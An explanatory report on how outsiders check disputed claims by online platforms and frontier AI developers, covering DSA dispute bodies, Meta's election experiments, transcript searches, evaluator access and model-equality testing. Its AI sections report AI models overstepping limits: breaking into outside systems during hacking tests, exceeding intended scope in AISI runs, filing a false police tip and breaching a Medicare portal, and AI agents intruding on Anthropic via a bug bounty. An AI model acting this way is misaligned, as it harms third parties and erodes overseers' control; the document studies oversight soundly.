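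Anyone in the same position can ask several people to search for the account from different devices and save dated screenshots. They can then demand the platform's reasons under the DSA and their personal data under data protection law. Mekić made both demands. In a separate case, the court ordered X to explain how it had processed his data or pay a €4,000 penalty, but Leiden University (2025) reported that he and X were back in court in March 2025.

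### Dispute bodies that cannot bind a platform

Suing over $1.87 makes sense only to establish a principle. For other cases, Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) created out-of-court dispute bodies, which national regulators certify as independent and expert. There were eleven by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026).

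A user can complain to a dispute settlement body because a platform removed a post or suspended an account, or because it left up a post the user had reported. The body checks that it handles the subject of the complaint and asks the platform for the content. It then decides whether the platform followed its own rules or, at some bodies, the law. The system is currently free for users, and the platform pays even if it wins. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

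One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which it could consider about 12,400. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results of the 10,285 decisions it made:

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
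| Found for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

The overturn rate is 59 per cent if we count only the cases in which someone reviewed the content, and 88 per cent if we include default decisions. The lower figure is better evidence about moderation, because default decisions were made without judging whether the post broke the rules. Defaults were especially common in disputes over suspended accounts, where Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases.

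Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to send the content, and that they sometimes claim they can't find it. Platforms may also have legitimate reasons for not sending it. In October 2025 YouTube said that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data with it, as *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

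User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of its concluded cases, including procedural wins. The share was 72.1 per cent in cases with a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights.

Compliance varies widely between platforms. User Rights measures how often a platform ends up treating content the way User Rights thought it should, including cases where the two agreed from the start. The rate was nearly 90 per cent for TikTok and about 13 per cent for Meta. Complainants got what they had asked for in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and under 7 per cent against Meta. Appeals Centre Europe still lacks consistent data on compliance. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups and knows of only a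 handful that the platforms carried out.

Sullivan and colleagues blame some of the system's problems on its fee structure. They describe a laboratory experiment in which access to a dispute body made moderation more accurate. In that experiment, however, decisions were binding and users paid a fee that they got back only if they won. The bodies operating today compete for users, so none charges them such a fee. Sullivan and colleagues think this encourages quantity over quality. They are affiliated with an industry partnership of platforms, which pay for the cases, but the incentive they describe seems real.

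The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study published in November 2026, says the system is working and developing but depends on clearer law and better cooperation. The study did not evaluate whether the large platforms comply with Article 21. On 4 December, the Commission opened a wider evaluation of the DSA that will also cover the dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

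### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The dispute bodies review only the decisions that somebody chose to challenge, so the 59 per cent does not mean that platforms get most of their decisions wrong.

Suppose a platform removes 1 million posts and 2 per cent of the removals are wrong. One in ten wrongful removals leads to a complaint, as does one in a thousand correct removals. The dispute body therefore receives 2,000 justified complaints and 980 unjustified ones. If it decides every case correctly, it will overturn 67 per cent of the decisions it reviews, though the platform's error rate is 2 per cent.

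Case selection has a particularly strong effect at Appeals Centre Europe. Over a third of the decisions it made after seeing the content concerned posts that the three campaign groups had reported, mostly as hate speech. These groups look for posts that break the rules, so one would expect them to win often, and they won 68 per cent of the time. The centre overturned 63 per cent of platforms' decisions to leave content up, 52 per cent of their decisions to remove it and 35 per cent of their account suspensions. The overall overturn rate could therefore change a lot just because people sent in a different mix of cases.

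Platforms' internal appeals have the same problem on a far larger scale. Maynard, in *DSA appeals*, adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39.1 per cent. A platform that corrects its mistakes will have a higher reversal rate than one that rejects every appeal. The number of reversals is more informative than the rate because it gives a rough minimum for how many mistakes the platforms made.

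As with X's rejections of researchers, measuring the error rate would take a blind review of a random sample, here drawn from both the posts the platform removed and those it left up. Dispute bodies can't do this with the cases people send them. They are better at finding particular weaknesses, such as hate speech in Slovak that automated filters fail to catch.

### What Facebook left out about cross-check

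Meta created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, and pays for it through a trust. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, so the board has more power over the outcome than an Article 21 body, but it still depends on Meta for much of its information.

In 2021 the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and asked about cross-check, a system that gave certain prominent users' posts an extra review before Facebook removed them. The board recommended that Facebook publish how often cross-check decisions were wrong compared with ordinary ones. Facebook replied that this was not feasible and that it used the system for only a small number of decisions. That September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, based on leaked documents, that cross-check had covered 5.8 million users in 2020.

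The Oversight Board concluded in October 2021 that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming" about cross-check. Facebook had failed to mention the system when it referred the Trump case to the Board, and had given incomplete answers on other occasions. Facebook then admitted that it should not have said cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions, explaining that the number seemed small to teams that handled millions a day.

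This explanation is plausible, and it is another case of a missing denominator. A few thousand decisions a day may be a tiny share of the total yet include many of the most politically important posts. The board could have asked how many users and posts the system covered, over what period, and what share of all decisions that was. But without the leak, it might not have learned that the first answer was misleading, because it could not inspect Facebook's records itself.

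### Switching off the algorithm during an election

Platforms also make claims about how their ranking algorithms affect people, which nobody can test by reviewing individual posts. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let a group of academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an announcement from CSMaP, the New York University centre that took part.

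Guess and colleagues (2023) reported one of the experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They randomly gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm. The experiment ran from late September to late December 2020.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not change measurably. Other experiments in the project had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, for instance, found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Meta presented the research as further evidence that its platforms'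 main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

But Meta had changed its algorithm while the experiment was running. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency measures, some intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, and that Guess and colleagues had not taken this into account.

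Suppose, for example, that misinformation normally makes up 4 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 3.5 per cent of the chronological one, and that the emergency measures temporarily cut the algorithmic feed's share to 3 per cent. Researchers running an experiment during that period would find that the algorithm reduces misinformation, although it normally increases it.

Guess and colleagues stood by their results, replying that they had measured the feed as it was during the study and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm or period might give different results. In September 2024 the journal *Science* published the criticism and the reply as online letters, with an editorial on the importance of context, but did not retract the paper.

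The two sides disagreed about the version of the algorithm but hardly disputed the numbers. Random assignment made the comparison between the two feeds people actually had a fair one, and the emergency measures do not invalidate that comparison. They do weaken any general claim that Facebook's algorithm protects users from misinformation. This criticism applies less to the finding on attitudes, which doesn't depend directly on how much misinformation people saw, but that finding also applies to an unusual few months.

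Researchers who work with a platform should ask for a dated log of every change to its ranking system during the study, and agree beforehand to report results separately for the periods before and after any large change. Meta's promise not to censor the findings was valuable, but it didn't ensure that readers learned what the control group had been seeing. Michael Wagner, an academic invited to observe the project, considered the research trustworthy but objected that the outside researchers' independence depended on Meta's permission.

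Later experiments on X didn't need such permission. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One reason seems to be that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards. If Facebook's algorithm works in a similar way, an experiment that only switches it off could miss effects it has already had.

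Another team used a browser extension to vary how much hostile and anti-democratic content 1,256 volunteers saw on X during the 2024 campaign. Science Media Centre Spain reports that ten days of this changed how polarised they were, and says the result contradicts the Meta studies. That goes too far. The results could both be right, because this team varied one kind of content, on a different platform, four years later.

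## Disputes with the developers of frontier AI models

Anthropic, OpenAI and a few other companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Like Meta during the 2020 election, they often change a system before outsiders have finished studying it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had in mid-July, and outside reviews followed in October and November. Much of the decisive evidence is in transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did. The developer normally keeps these and usually shows them to outsiders only under contract.

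### Searching the transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems on three occasions. The models were taking tests of their hacking skills and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Preparing for the outside review had therefore uncovered an incident before METR reported anything.

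Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Finding the four incidents again is weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. Outsiders couldn't easily check the result by sampling. If they read 30,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over and found no incidents, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 47,000 among the 472 million. An outsider could test the search better by planting realistic fake incidents in the logs and counting how many it finds.

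People also disagreed about the cause. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about this letter. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

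The misconfiguration was present in all four incidents, so their transcripts alone can't show what Claude would have done without it. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is more informative because AISI had connected the model to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), affecting real people and organisations. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur without a misconfiguration. But AISI tested a different model from the one in the January incident, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

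AISI published its own account in August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment. An evaluator that runs its own tests has the transcripts, which puts it in a much stronger position than one that has to ask for them.

### What evaluators agree to

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to over two dozen questions. Two later reviews had very different terms:

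| | October 2026 review of misalignment risk | November 2026 assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could use | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights | To redact any part or veto publication | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

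The review with less access was published intact, while the one with more access lost most of its best evidence. That isn't surprising, since an evaluator who has seen little has little confidential information to reveal. So giving an evaluator better access doesn't necessarily give readers more to check.

The most useful term in the November contract let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, but nearly any good evidence of how quickly a company does research could fit that description.

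METR had used a similar statement in a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell a harmless redaction from one that hides the main weakness.

In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team roughly the access an employee has. Сизов (2026) says in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether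 it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Other financial ties can also compromise them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

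Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. A month after Gyges wrote this, Anthropic announced that it had given up its veto, which weakens the argument somewhat, as does the sharp criticism of Anthropic that METR has published. But the point about authority still seems right, because Anthropic could presumably end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't send its government examiners home.

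### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

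*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of this argument. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

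The reason for agreeing matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 1 per cent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1 per cent. If the next model is so much more capable that the 1 per cent becomes 50 per cent, the risk rises to 5 per cent, even though its goals and the monitoring are no worse.

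METR's reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who saw only the public evidence would have been too confident in the monitoring, and they still can't examine the withheld examples. But the reviewers could say how those examples had changed their view, which is more useful than saying only that some evidence is confidential.

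Anthropic commented on the review before publication. METR changed some wording and clarified a few points but kept all its conclusions. The two sides may not disagree much, since Anthropic's report lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might notice more often that they are being tested, than Anthropic believes. After METR reviewed a pilot version of such a report in 2025, Anthropic largely agreed with the criticism but did not endorse every concern.

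METR had reached a similar verdict earlier in 2026 on a different risk, that a model could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticised the sample size and the wording. One answer can matter in a small survey. Even if 15 randomly chosen users all say no, up to 20 per cent of similar users could still say yes, by the rule of three. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes, but recommended that people read the first one.

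In November the disagreement was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

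The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the limit. An estimate of 1.97 with any reasonable margin of error can't establish that the true figure is below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so publishing all of it might not have ended the disagreement. But giving the central estimate and its range would have avoided most of the confusion over the public wording.

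### Cathedral's intrusion

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked for the US government's DOGE cost-cutting programme, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems.

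The most detailed account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on *The Washington Post*. Both companies accept that Cathedral got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic used but other firms had made. Cathedral's draft report describes access to meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that it never reached customers' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI code or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

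They disagree about three things:

| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Cathedral follow the rules of the programme? | It kept its access to data to an absolute minimum | It broke some of the rules | Both companies' logs, compared with the rules |
| Did it disclose everything it did? | Its spokesperson declined to comment to the press | No | Logs from Anthropic and the software vendors |
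| How serious was the intrusion? | It should be a wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security | Better evidence of what an attacker could have reached next, though part of this is opinion |

Anthropic also says that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. The logs would show whether this is true, but Anthropic is judging its own performance from its own records. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarming results.

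The closest thing to a neutral opinion came from Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's draft at *The Washington Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though he said such weaknesses are common. His opinion supports Cathedral's account of the flaws, but he could not tell from the draft whether Cathedral had left anything out.

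No one has the job of deciding the rest. Anthropic wrote the programme's rules and applies them itself. It has notified federal officials, who could investigate, but they have no particular reason to rule on whether a startup followed a private company's rules. The two companies could choose a forensic firm together, give it their logs, and agree to publish its answers to the first two questions.

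The case also shows a weakness in proposals to protect good-faith testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who follow rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts for such research. The second promise matters because many companies' terms forbid things safety testers have to do, such as asking for dangerous instructions. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose would give similar protection by law.

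But a tester accused of breaking the rules may lose that protection just when they need it. A safe harbour therefore also needs someone other than the company to decide whether the tester complied. Testers can help themselves by keeping a timestamped record of every action their agents take and by getting written permission before moving from one company's software to another's.

### When the affected organisation has records

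Some people can check a developer's account without seeing its transcripts, because the model did something to their own systems.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

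OpenAI had a more serious case in Australia. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the government didn't learn of it until September. *Information Age* reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The Philadelphia police can look up what the tip said, when it arrived and whether any officer acted on it. The Australian government can compare OpenAI's account with the portal's access logs, if the logs are detailed enough to show which records the agent opened. Both need the developer's transcripts to find out why the model acted as it did, whether it kept copies of anything, and how many other organisations it affected, because their own files can't answer those questions.

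The delays also make the developer's account harder to check. If a portal keeps its access logs for 60 days, the records of an incident in early June are gone by early August, and the government has to rely on what the developer says happened.

Sometimes the affected organisation notices first. Hugging Face itself reported the break-in at the company, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record. OpenAI could hardly dispute that the break-in had happened, since Hugging Face had found it independently.

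### Checking which model answers

Outsiders who test a model usually reach it through an API and have to trust the provider about which model they are testing. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy. It could also change the model after an unfavorable test and then say that the testers' results are wrong.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. A function *k* measures how similar two answers to a prompt are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. With *x* and *x*′ drawn from the trusted copy and *y* and *y*′ from the API, the test estimates

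MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

The result, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²), is zero if both sources give each answer equally often. Suppose the prompt has a yes-or-no answer, and *k* is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy outputs yes 70 per cent of the time and the API 50 per cent. The three averages are then 0.58, 0.50 and 0.50, so MMD² is 0.08.

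Small samples will differ somewhat by chance. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the figure, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

With about ten answers per prompt, the method detected a range of altered models with a median success rate of about 77 per cent. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had served the right model, one would expect only one or two such results by chance.

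This doesn't show that 11 companies were cheating, because a compressed copy, different software or a hidden instruction added to each prompt could all change the answers, sometimes without making them worse. The company can settle the cause by disclosing its settings so that the tester can apply them to the trusted copy.

The method also needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or OpenAI's leading models. They can still save a large set of answers on the day of a test and compare them with later answers. That would show whether the model has changed since the test, but not whether the model tested was the one advertised.

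A provider that replaces the model only some of the time is much harder to catch. If it sends a share *s* of requests to a substitute, the difference between the two sets of probabilities is *s* times its full size, and MMD², which depends on the square of that difference, is *s*² times its full value. Replacing one request in ten therefore cuts MMD² to a hundredth, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

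*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text struggled to detect partial or subtle substitutions of one model for another. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word worked better, but many providers don't reveal those probabilities.

Hardware attestation would avoid most of these problems. A secure chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint with a key that the provider can't copy. The customer compares it with a published fingerprint of the right model. If the weights are secret, an evaluator who has examined them could vouch for the fingerprint without releasing them. Customers would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider would have to agree to use the system. Attestation also proves only which model ran, not that it is accurate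 or safe.

### Who can demand the evidence

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model through an API or the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. These powers would suit a dispute over what a model can do, because the experts wouldn't need the developer's permission to publish a conclusion, though the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

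The United States has no equivalent federal law for frontier models. The FTC's power to demand documents, which it used with Evolv, mainly covers unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so the Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate whether the company's statements to investors are misleading. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give officials the power to inspect the companies' files.

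California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can subpoena evidence and is the only one who can sue for penalties.

*Fortune* reported the first well-known dispute over compliance in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it believed the model could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied.

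Most of this dispute is about what a sentence means, which no test of the model can settle. If OpenAI's reading is right, there is still a factual question about how long the model could work alone. The attorney general could investigate that by obtaining OpenAI's test results.

If a law requires companies to keep their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. The list that Mowshowitz reproduces includes a complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic could fall short of its broader safety policy on internal use without violating SB 53's requirement that it follow its framework.

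Neither the Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have used these powers to decide a factual dispute about a frontier model.
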